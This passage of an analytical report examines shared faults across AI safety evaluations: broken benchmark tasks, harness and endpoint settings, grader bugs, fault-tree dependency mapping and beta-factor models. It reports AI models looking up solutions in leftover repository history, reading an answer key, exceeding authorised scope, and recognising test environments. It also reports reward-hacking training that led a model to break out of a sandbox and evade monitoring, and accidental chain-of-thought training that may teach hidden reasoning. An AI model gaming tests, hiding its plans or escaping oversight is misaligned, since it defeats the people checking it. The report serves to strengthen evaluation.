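A faulty task affects every model that takes the test, whichever harness it uses. The clearest recent case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the group corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

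This error affected models almost uniformly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrected version of FrontierMath ranked models similarly but gave them all higher scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers of the corrected version. In the old version, 43% of the problems in those tiers were faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and got no credit for the others would have scored 57%. If FrontierMath had tested for a dangerous ability with a threshold of 60%, even that model would have fallen below it.

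Repeated runs had not exposed the errors. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems, and only one of these was a problem that no other run had solved. Some of the rest were probably too hard for current models, but others had wrong answer keys, which a model cannot overcome by trying again, so it was easy to mistake these errors for difficulty.

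The errors also affected Epoch AI's index of 264 models, which combines scores from 59 benchmarks, including FrontierMath. For models without a score on the corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch rescales the old score so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. An old score of 40% therefore becomes about 70%. This is reasonable if the errors affected all models equally, but it would be less accurate if some models matched the wrong answers more often than others.

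#### Stanford's search for invalid questions

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses models' answers to choose which questions experts should check. The method assumes that a model's total score captures everything relevant about its ability, which implies that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Stronger models should then do better on every question, so success on one question should correlate positively with success on the others. If the correlation is low or negative, the question may be ambiguous, have the wrong answer in its answer key, or have a grader that rejects good answers.

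The researchers applied this method to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on most of them, and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. The 84% measures how well the method finds flawed questions, not how much of any benchmark is invalid.

The study is also the source of a widely repeated 5% figure, which Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), applied to AI benchmarks in general. In the paper, 5% is the share of questions that an earlier audit found invalid in one benchmark, the school mathematics test GSM8K. That share depends on what counts as invalid. When Truong and colleagues included grading errors, they judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid, nearly all because of grading errors. Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1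 from third-lowest to second place, so the faults had not affected all models equally.

One of the nine benchmarks, AIR-Bench, tests safety. A question in Australian slang asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" to test whether the model would write a harmful stereotype of a woman. Models that took "bird" literally and wrote about birds got better safety scores. This false pass, caused by misunderstanding, favours weaker models.

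The method relies on differences between models' results, so it is good at finding interactions but poor at finding common-cause faults that affect every model. If a broken grader fails every model on a question, the results for that question do not vary and there is no correlation to calculate. Using similar models can also hide faults. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

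#### Tasks that do not run

Some valid tasks fail on a particular tester's computers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of them, for reasons such as tests that need internet access the sandbox does not allow. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before moving to all 500. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that OpenAI averaged o3-mini's results over four trials and Google averaged Gemini 3's over ten. Averaging reduces noise but does not make scores on different sets of problems comparable.

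Epoch can show that the harm in this case is small. Removing 16 problems could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and it changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1. A known exclusion whose maximum effect has been calculated is much less worrying than a broken task that stays in the test and counts as a failure.

### Harness tools, limits and memory

The harness strongly affects results on tests in which a model acts over many steps. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness (which it calls the scaffold) shifted SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The size of the effect probably depends somewhat on the model, since the two ranges would otherwise differ only by noise.

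In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified test and reran key models. Epoch says performance improved significantly but gives no figure. It made all three changes in one release, so the rerun cannot show which of them raised the scores. It does show that the earlier scores partly measured Epoch's setup. Epoch sensibly gave the test a new version number and left the old scores out of its default graph, because readers could otherwise have mistaken a better harness for progress in AI.

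The next day, Epoch fixed a bug that had miscounted the tokens Google's models used for reasoning. The bug was in a shared harness but affected only one company's models, so it is a potential interaction. Epoch does not expect existing scores to change, and models rarely come near its token limits. In a test with a tight limit, the same bug could have let Google's models use more or fewer tokens than their competitors.

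The misleading prompts in the AI Security Institute's July tests suggest that prompts can affect what agents do more than how they answer multiple-choice questions.

#### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the model has to work out by playing. Its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, gave every model the same minimal harness, which let a model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations to fit in its memory. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

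When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* report the results. The Provider Adapter is the harness that preserves reasoning.

| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
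| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Not given | 7.8% | Not given |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Many reports, including TNW's own, nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as though the model accounted for the whole difference. When both models use the standard harness, the gap is 54.9 points rather than 92.1, which is still a large improvement.

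The harness effect also seems to differ between models. Astra gained 37 percentage points from the adapter. If Sol's score tripled from 7.8%, as OpenAI's result would suggest, Sol would gain only about 16 points, but its gain would be larger than Astra's in proportion to its starting score. The model above adds effects in percentage points, which is convenient but can be misleading close to 0% or 100%.

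A common minimal harness is better for comparing models, while Epoch AI recommends a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for finding out how far the best models can go. For a safety test, the higher result should generally count. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the adapter's result, but the adapter uses documented features that any developer, including an attacker, could use. If a score of 90% on this test had been the threshold for a dangerous ability, Astra would have wrongly passed under the standard harness.

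Rankings are uncertain for the same reason. TNW also reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Astra's lead with the standard harness may therefore be weak evidence of the gap between the best complete systems. The foundation now plans to publish both kinds of result side by side.

### Starting conditions and leftover answers

A test environment can give a model too much help as well as too little. A setup error in the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy tests gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start, and both models broke in in every run they completed.

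GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence about its performance under the conditions the institute tested. At the 95% confidence level, this implies a success rate of at least 78%. But the model had the extra access in every run, so the results don't establish how often it would succeed without it. Agreement between the two models adds little because both had the same help. As well as giving a general boost, the extra access may have helped a model more if it was already good enough to exploit it.

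Unlike most of the faults in this section, this error makes a false alarm more likely. The most important question is whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break in from the intended starting point, and that would be fairly easy to settle, since a single success with everything else in order would show that it can. Estimating how reliably it does so would take more runs.

IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reports that the sandbox contained each project's full version history, including changes programmers had made after the problem was reported. The model looked up the solution there. A weaker or more obedient model might never have looked, so one configuration mistake could inflate some models' scores but not others. Epoch deletes the later history before each run and blocks network access.

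### Settings at the model endpoint

Even with sound tasks and a sound harness, a tester can test the wrong thing, because the endpoint determines what responds. This matters especially for open-weight models, which many companies host. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst two, according to a chart that The Decoder describes.

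The model was as capable as before, but some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, or cut them off at a lower token limit than they advertised. Others rejected requests because they had received too many. In this experiment, Epoch counted an answer as wrong if it still had an error after up to three retries. For its published results, Epoch normally reruns failed requests in all but extreme cases. In a test of dangerous abilities, counting these errors as wrong answers could let a model falsely pass because a server was overloaded.

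Newer models fared worse than established ones because providers had less time to fix their bugs. This is a problem for safety testing, which is most useful when a model is new. Pre-release tests usually avoid it by using the developer's own endpoint, but as the first section explained, every outside tester then depends on that endpoint.

The software that connects testers to providers can fail too. Services such as OpenRouter pass requests for many models to many providers through one interface. When Epoch tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through OpenRouter, Amazon's service did not receive the correct setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all produced the same performance.

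Identical results at every setting are a good reason to check whether the setting was applied, but they do not prove that it wasn't. AIgazine, reporting a social media post by Epoch, describes a bug in Epoch's code that ran GPT-5 at medium effort when the test called for high. After Epoch fixed the bug and repeated the test, high effort did slightly better, but the two versions still had the same overall score on Epoch's index. Epoch could not have known without the rerun that the bug had barely affected the conclusion, and on a task that needs more reasoning the same bug might have hidden a real difference.

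A setting can also be correct but unrepresentative. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement, according to TNW, including GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, and OpenAI said it was considering whether to reverse the change. The lower score may describe the product better, but the higher one is more relevant to what the model could do inside OpenAI or for someone who stole it.

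OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Only variation between runs is noise in the sense used here, since the model version and the harness are choices that a company can disclose. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score. This would let outsiders tell whether a company had corrected a fault or switched to a more flattering setup.

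### Scoring code

Graders often make simple mistakes. On one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although prices in the question had two decimal places. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no model credit for an answer in the wrong format, a rule that hurt only the models that were bad at following the format. As a result, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, when random guessing would give 25%.

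Scoring flaws are common in tests of AI agents as well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) audited ten popular ones. It asked whether a passing result really means that the agent completed the task, and whether an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability in question. Seven benchmarks had flaws of the first kind, seven had flaws of the second, and some of the errors changed estimates of performance by up to 100% in relative terms. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) brings together several examples:

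- An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service.
- Broken selectors, the rules a grader uses to find items on a web page, led to a 28% underestimate on browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use.
- Additional test cases changed 24% of the leaderboard entries for one version of SWE-bench and 41% for another.

The do-nothing agent is a useful check because its correct score is known in advance. It should fail a test of ability but pass a test of harmful behaviour, since it does nothing harmful. An agent that crashes at the start can therefore look perfectly safe in the second kind of test, so the tester also needs an agent known to misbehave, to confirm that the grader can detect it.

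OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, inspired by the Hugging Face breach, of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra did so in 0% of cases. A broken grader could also produce that number, but GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases. This comparison indicates that the grader can detect the behaviour, whether or not OpenAI intended it as a check. The 0% result could still be misleading, since Astra might have recognised the test or misbehaved in ways that the grader did not look for.

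SWE-bench Verified can score models too low or too high. It runs a fixed set of software tests on the model's code, and a good solution can fail because some tests require details that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found evidence that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which gave them the missing details. OpenAI stopped reporting scores for this reason. The tasks are public, so many developers could have trained on them by accident, which makes the benchmark itself a coupling factor.

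Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed a top score of 97% on the benchmark by September 2026. Epoch had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. A model could still reach 97% by correctly guessing the intended solutions to ambiguous problems, but the two figures also fit OpenAI's suspicion that some models already had the answers.

Code that passes the automated grader can also be worse than it appears. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed solutions that the grader had accepted, and they would not have added many of them to their software. The sample covered 95 of the 500 problems. The rejections are not necessarily all grading errors, since maintainers may also reject working code for reasons such as style.

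Testers often discover such faults only after using the results. *EnvOS* (2026) audited its own simulated workplace for computer-using agents and found 11 defects, seven of which had already produced verdicts on models. Such an audit reflects well on the people who run the test, and the number of defects is a reason to be more cautious about tests that nobody has audited.

### Faults that enter during training

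A shared fault can also reach safety tests through the model itself. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, in a fraction of its training runs, it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments.

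Developers try to avoid letting a model's written reasoning affect its reward, because training rewards whatever scores well. Suppose a model writes down a plan to cheat. If the reasoning affects its reward, a version that cheats without writing down the plan can score better, and training will favour it. The model may learn to hide the plan rather than to stop cheating.

Every later test that relies on reading the model's reasoning is then weaker. A developer, an outside firm and a government institute could each use their own working harness, tasks and grader and still give the model a false pass, because it had learned to leave out the same kind of thought in every test. This report treats the training software as outside the evaluation pipeline, so a fault in that software belongs in the analysis as a separate event that can affect many tests, like the failure of a power line that supplies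 several pumps.

Anthropic did not name the affected models in this disclosure or say how large the fraction was. The company froze changes to its production training environments in April 2026 to deal with this and other faults, so the affected runs probably happened before then. Claude Mythos Preview was in training in February and could have been affected, but the dates alone do not show that it was. Outside testers would need a list of models to know which of their past results to reconsider.

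The size of the effect is also unknown. Anthropic describes hidden reasoning as a concern but has not reported measuring it in the affected models. A brief exposure might have changed very little. Testers cannot check this by reading the models' reasoning alone, because reasoning that hides a plan well could look the same as honest reasoning.

The freeze lasted about a month. Anthropic rebuilt the software, added safeguards against training on reasoning, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities for reward hacking. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

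In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment used a far higher share of faulty environments than normal, so it shows the harm these faults can cause but not how they affected any released model. It also did not isolate the effect of training on reasoning.

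Tests that examine a model's actions are less exposed to this fault. Anthropic's monitor for the Mythos 5 incident caught far more when it did not have access to the model's reasoning, although nobody has shown that accidental training was the cause. But a tester who examines only actions may not see a harmful plan until the model has begun to carry it out.

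## Mapping what evaluations have in common

Testers found most of the faults described so far only after those faults had distorted a score or let a model out of its sandbox. Dependency mapping looks for shared weak points earlier. An analyst writes down what several tests have in common and works out what would follow if each shared part failed, whether or not anyone has ever seen it fail. The method comes from nuclear risk analysis and has five steps:

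1. List the components of every test.
2. Mark the components, people and procedures that two or more tests share.
3. Put tests that share something into common-cause groups, which are sets that could fail together.
4. Draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted outcome back to the faults that could produce it.
5. Read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to produce that outcome.

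### Listing the components

The list has to be specific. "Inspect" is too vague an entry for a harness, because two testers may run versions released months apart, and a bug may exist in only one of them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends recording the configuration in force while the software runs, including the model version, the rules and safeguards it has loaded, and the host. A software package can silently load a reduced set of rules, so its name alone doesn't show what was running. Epoch AI had a similar problem with GPT-5, when a bug caused a test to run at medium reasoning effort instead of high. A list drawn up from the test plan would have recorded the effort as high.

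If an AI model does the grading, the list should also cover what that model depends on, such as its model family, training data, tools and host. An ordinary grading program has fewer dependencies, but it can still share some with an AI grader. If both read the same logs, a fault that cuts the logs short will distort the results of both. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that people can share a mistaken specification, which no software inventory would include. For example, two teams could write completely separate graders from the same wrong description of success.

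### Marking what the tests share

The nuclear guideline NUREG/CR-5485 lists eight coupling factors for analysts to check. Each has a reasonable counterpart in AI testing:

| Same... | In a power plant | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Pumps built to one drawing | Tests that follow one published benchmark or use the same customary token limit |
| Hardware | Valves with the same parts | The same version of a harness, sandbox image or grader model |
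| Function | Pumps that all sit idle until an emergency | Tests that look for an ability in the same way, such as by capture-the-flag |
| Staff | One maintenance crew | The same task author, or one firm that runs tests for several developers |
| Procedures | One maintenance manual | The same rules about which safeguards to switch off or which version of a model to test |
| Interface | Pumps wired to one control system | The same model endpoint, or the same service for passing requests to it |
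| Location | Pumps in one room that could flood | The same cloud host or data centre |
| Environment | The same heat, damp or vibration | The same network rules, outside websites or load on the servers |

The match is weakest for hardware. Two pumps of the same model wear at different rates, whereas two copies of one harness version contain the same bugs. Sharing a software version therefore links evaluations more strongly than sharing a model links pumps, although a bug may affect only certain tasks.

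Location probably matters less in AI testing than in a plant. An outage at a cloud host usually stops the runs, as an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, and the missing data is obvious. A false pass is more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong.

Shared procedures are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers often examined only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Testers who worked this way would all miss a danger that arose earlier, while the developer was using the model internally, even if they shared no code. The Hugging Face breach arose well before the pre-release testing stage. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been working to become an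 embedded evaluator (one that works inside a developer with access like an employee's), but the point about timing holds regardless.

### Forming the groups

The checklist does not specify how many factors two tests must share to belong in the same group. Nuclear analysts face the same problem. *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that the American standard requires analysts to consider factors such as design, environment and maintenance, but that no guidance explains how to weigh them. The groups in the NRC's own plant models depend on the modelers' experience.

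The report's rule of thumb is to group redundant components together if analysts use the same pooled failure data for them. AI testers have no comparable data on how often harnesses or graders fail, so for now they have to rely on judgement.

Drawing more groups is not always more cautious, because overlapping groups can count one shared failure several times and overstate the risk. At one site with five diesel generators, the regulator's models contained seven overlapping groups, and the report proposes replacing them with a single group in each reactor's model. AI tests will often belong to more than one group, for instance because two tests share a harness and all of a model's tests share an endpoint. These overlaps don't cause double counting as long as each group represents a different cause.

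#### Different tests with identical parts

NUREG/CR-5485 also has a rule for redundant components that differ in design but contain identical parts. Analysts should not assume that such components are fully independent. They can instead break the components down and put the identical parts in their own group.

For example, a reactor in 1998 had some backup pumps driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, which is a standard form of diversity. Pumps of both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. Both types needed packing, so varying what drove them did not protect against this fault.

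The NRC report nevertheless recommends leaving failures like this out of the explicit calculations and treating their possibility as a known source of uncertainty. It found no other case affecting such mixed pumps between 2006 and 2020, so any estimate would be very uncertain. This is sensible when the aim is to calculate a probability. But a map should show what a single fault could affect, so it should include an identical part even if nobody can say how often that part fails.

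In AI testing, two organisations might write their own harnesses but use the same library to start their sandboxes, or the same AI model as a grader. The report's warning that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design also applies to the tests themselves, since two firms could assemble theirs from the same public collection and sell them under different names.

### A fault tree for three tests

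H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Fault trees use two main kinds of junctions, called gates. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, the event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. AND gates therefore represent redundancy.

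A fault tree is useful even without probabilities. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that an early estimate of a mission's chance of success was so low that it discouraged the agency from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on methods that identify what can fail without estimating how often.

Suppose a developer uses three tests to check a new model for dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer runs test A, an outside firm runs test B, and a government institute runs test C. All three tests reach the model through the developer's endpoint, and tests A and B use the same harness. The developer will treat the model as dangerous if any test finds these capabilities.

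There are five faults to consider. E is a fault in the endpoint, such as a safeguard that is on when the testers think it is off. H is a fault in the shared harness. A, B and C each stand for a fault that affects only the test of that name, such as a bad task or a broken grader. Each fault is serious enough to make any test it reaches miss the ability. In words, the tree looks like this:

- All three tests miss the ability (AND gate)
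  - Test A misses it (OR gate): E, H or A
  - Test B misses it (OR gate): E, H or B
  - Test C misses it (OR gate): E or C

E appears three times and H twice. These repetitions represent the common causes, and an analyst who gave each test its own separate "endpoint fault" would lose them. To find the minimal cut sets, write OR as addition and AND as multiplication:

all three miss = (E + H + A) × (E + H + B) × (E + C)

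Two rules simplify the result. An event combined with itself is still one event, so E × E = E. And if E is enough by itself, "E and H" adds nothing, so E + EH = E. This leaves:

all three miss = E + HC + ABC

The minimal cut sets are:

1. the endpoint is faulty (E);
2. the harness is faulty and test C has its own fault (H and C);
3. each test has its own fault (A, B and C).

Each of the five faults is either present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. All three tests miss the ability in 21 of them, and each of those 21 contains at least one of these cut sets.

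A single fault in the endpoint defeats all three of the developer's tests, so engineers would call the endpoint a single point of failure. Adding ten more tests through the same endpoint would not change this. If the institute reached the model by a separate route, such as its own copy of the model, no single fault on this list could defeat all three tests. The smallest cut set is not necessarily the most likely, since two common faults may coincide more often than one rare fault occurs.

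#### How the tree can change

The cut sets depend on the developer's decision rule. If the developer acts only when at least two tests find the ability, it will overlook the danger whenever two tests miss it, and the minimal cut sets become E, H, AB, AC and BC. The harness is now a single point of failure too, even though the software hasn't changed. Requiring agreement between tests can reduce false alarms, but here it also means that a harness fault alone can lead the developer to clear a dangerous model.

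A shared part that nobody has noticed can do similar damage. Suppose tests A and C turn out to use the same AI model as a grader, and call a fault in that model G. The tree gains two more cut sets, "G and H" and "G and B". In the original tree, a working endpoint and a test C with no faults of its own were enough to catch the danger, but with the shared grader they are not.

Each unwanted outcome also needs its own tree. If the outcome is a model breaking out of any of the three sandboxes, the top gate is an OR gate, because a single breakout is enough to cause it. More tests make a false pass less likely, at least where the faults are separate, but they also give a model more chances to break out.

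All of these trees leave out the model itself, which is common to every test of it. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, separate harnesses and graders will not help. A recognisable environment makes a test easier to detect. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. If several tests use one platform, the same clues could reveal to a model that each of them is a test.

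### Who tests whose models

The real industry has more developers and testers than this example, and public documents reveal only some of the links between them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire among the four.

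METR itself lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Together with the cyber tests by Irregular and the AI Security Institute, this gives the following partial map:

| Developer | METR | Irregular | AI Security Institute | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded team, reviews of risk reports | Cyber tests | Cyber tests | SecureBio, Accenture |
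| OpenAI | Embedded assessment | Cyber tests | Cyber tests | Apollo Research, Goodfire |
| Meta | Pilot risk assessment | Cyber tests | | |
| Google DeepMind | Pilot risk assessment | | | |
| Amazon | Pilot risk assessment | | | |
| Moonshot | | | | Frontier Security |

An empty cell means missing information. It is not evidence that the two organisations have never worked together.

METR appears in five of the six rows and Irregular in three, which links the evaluations through shared staff and procedures. If METR's method for judging risk were mistaken, the error could affect its assessments of five developers, even if each assessment used different software. This concentration may well continue, because companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and few organisations have experience assessing the most advanced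 models.

The map can also rule links out. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face breach or in the test in which Kimi K3 read the answer key. Frontier Security, an American firm, ran the Kimi test using the AI Security Institute's benchmark software, so the map links that test to the institute's software instead. The allowlist that let the model reach the answers was meant for maintaining software packages. If the list came with the institute's software, the common-cause group includes everyone who uses that software, but if Frontier wrote the list, the group includes only Frontier's own tests.

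#### Independence from the developer

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that as Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded outside testing, questions have arisen about how independent the field is. Such questions are usually about money and control. Anthropic's criteria, for example, rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

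These criteria are worthwhile, but they address only one kind of dependence. A nonprofit with no financial ties to Anthropic could still use the same harness, grader and endpoint as Anthropic's own staff, and a developer's own team could build a test that shares no software with the developer's other tests. A map should therefore record who pays and instructs each tester separately from which tools the tester uses. METR, for instance, says the companies it has worked with have given it access to models and tokens for its evaluations and research.

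Embedded evaluators with enough access could reduce one of the risks in the worked example by inspecting the endpoint's settings instead of relying on the developer's description. The endpoint would remain a single point of failure, but someone other than its owner would be checking it. How much this helps depends on how much access the evaluators get. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive pledged in September.

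### How far Inspect reaches

The most widely shared tool that outsiders can identify is Inspect, which the AI Security Institute released publicly in May 2024. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and a member of its technical staff calls the software "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Other government bodies have adopted Inspect and the institute's sandboxing tools. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and the early contributors included other safety institutes and leading AI developers.

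In the worked example, the institute's test and the outside firm's test used different harnesses. In practice, METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute all rely on the same framework, so a serious bug in its core could affect all three.

Their results can still fail separately, because each organisation adds its own tasks and code and may run a different version, and some assessments consist mostly of reading documents and interviewing staff. The wide use of Inspect also has a benefit, because hundreds of contributors have more chances to find a bug than one small team. Apollo said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build, and a framework written in a hurry could easily have more faults. But a bug that goes unnoticed in Inspect reaches many more tests.

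Evaluations can also share ready-made tests. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* states that Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains Inspect Evals, the library that contains these tests. The nonprofit now accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report problems and upload their logs. This should keep careless changes out, but it also means that everyone who uses the library depends on one organisation's review process.

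Organisations may soon share much more than the harness. The institute's Engineering Playbook covers five layers of infrastructure: the test framework, the sandboxes, the connection to model providers, the platform researchers work on, and the computing power for running large models. It includes open-source code for some of these layers. The institute observes that every team attempting serious evaluation currently builds much of this from scratch. That is expensive, but it gives the field some accidental diversity. An organisation that adopts all five layers will probably get better infrastructure than it could build alone, but it will also have more in common with every other organisation that does the same.

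### Who investigates after an incident

The same few organizations also investigate when something goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, and METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. METR also has a team embedded at Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI.

This arrangement lets an investigator who has worked on both cases compare them, and lets one who already knows a company's systems start faster. But a blind spot in METR's approach could affect both its assessment before an incident and its investigation afterwards. A second investigator, such as Redwood Research in the OpenAI case, gives some protection if the two do not rely on all the same evidence.

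Investigators often have to rely on the developer's transcripts and logs. If these are incomplete, every investigator who works from them will miss the same events. Records from the affected organisation are valuable because they come from another system. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion and reconstructed the attackers' actions itself, so investigators did not have to depend entirely on OpenAI.

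### What outsiders cannot see

Public documents tend to name organisations and occasionally software. They rarely give the harness version, the grader model, the cloud host, the task writers or the exact endpoint settings. Contracts are mostly private, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the terms that would show how responsibility was divided in the recent incidents have not become public. Outsiders can therefore confirm some links but can almost never confirm that a link is absent.

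Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol for grading audits follows the rule that "unknown is not independent." If a tester or developer withholds a system's lineage, which is their term for the record of the components it runs on, the protocol limits how much independence the audit can claim. The limit applies because nobody has demonstrated separation, and it does not imply that anyone shares a component.

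Testers can disclose a test's lineage without disclosing the test itself, so the rule need not punish legitimate secrecy. Some details should stay private, because publishing tasks can let models train on the answers and publishing details of a sandbox can help an attacker. Testers could publish the names and versions of their harness and grader while keeping the tasks private, or let a trusted third party compare confidential lists and report only the overlaps. Both options require accurate lists, so someone also has to check them against the software that is actually running.

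An analyst who cannot find out whether a component is shared can draw the tree twice, once with it separate and once with it shared. In the worked example, suppose the institute does not disclose its harness. If it is separate from the one used for tests A and B, a harness fault clears the model only when test C also has a fault of its own. If it is the same harness, the cut sets are E, H and ABC, and a harness fault is enough by itself to clear the model. Until the institute says which harness it used, the developer should assume that one bug could defeat all three tests.

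## The beta factor and the models that extend it

Minimal cut sets show which faults can defeat a system, but not how likely that is. To find the probability of a cut set, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of its faults, which is only valid if the faults are independent. Analysts can add a shared cause to the fault tree only if somebody has thought of it, so they also need an allowance for the shared causes that nobody has listed. The simplest allowance is the beta factor, which the nuclear safety engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s.

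Since the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, engineers have recognised common-cause failure as a dominant reason why redundant systems fail, according to *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013). But the study estimated its probability crudely, by taking the geometric mean of a lower and an upper limit. For the two pumps in the first section, the probability that both fail lies between 0.0001 (if they are independent) and 0.01 (if they always fail together), so the estimate is 0.001. Critics considered this rule very weak, and it gives the same answer however often pumps of that kind have failed together. Fleming's model replaced the geometric mean with a number that engineers could estimate from failure records.

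### Splitting a component's failure probability

Let *Q* be the probability that a component fails when the plant needs it, and let *β* be the share of that probability that comes from causes it shares with its group. Then *Q* has an independent part and a shared part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Two redundant components both fail if each has its own independent failure or if one shared cause strikes:

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

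The first term is squared because it requires two separate events, while the second requires only one. The sum counts some rare cases twice, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

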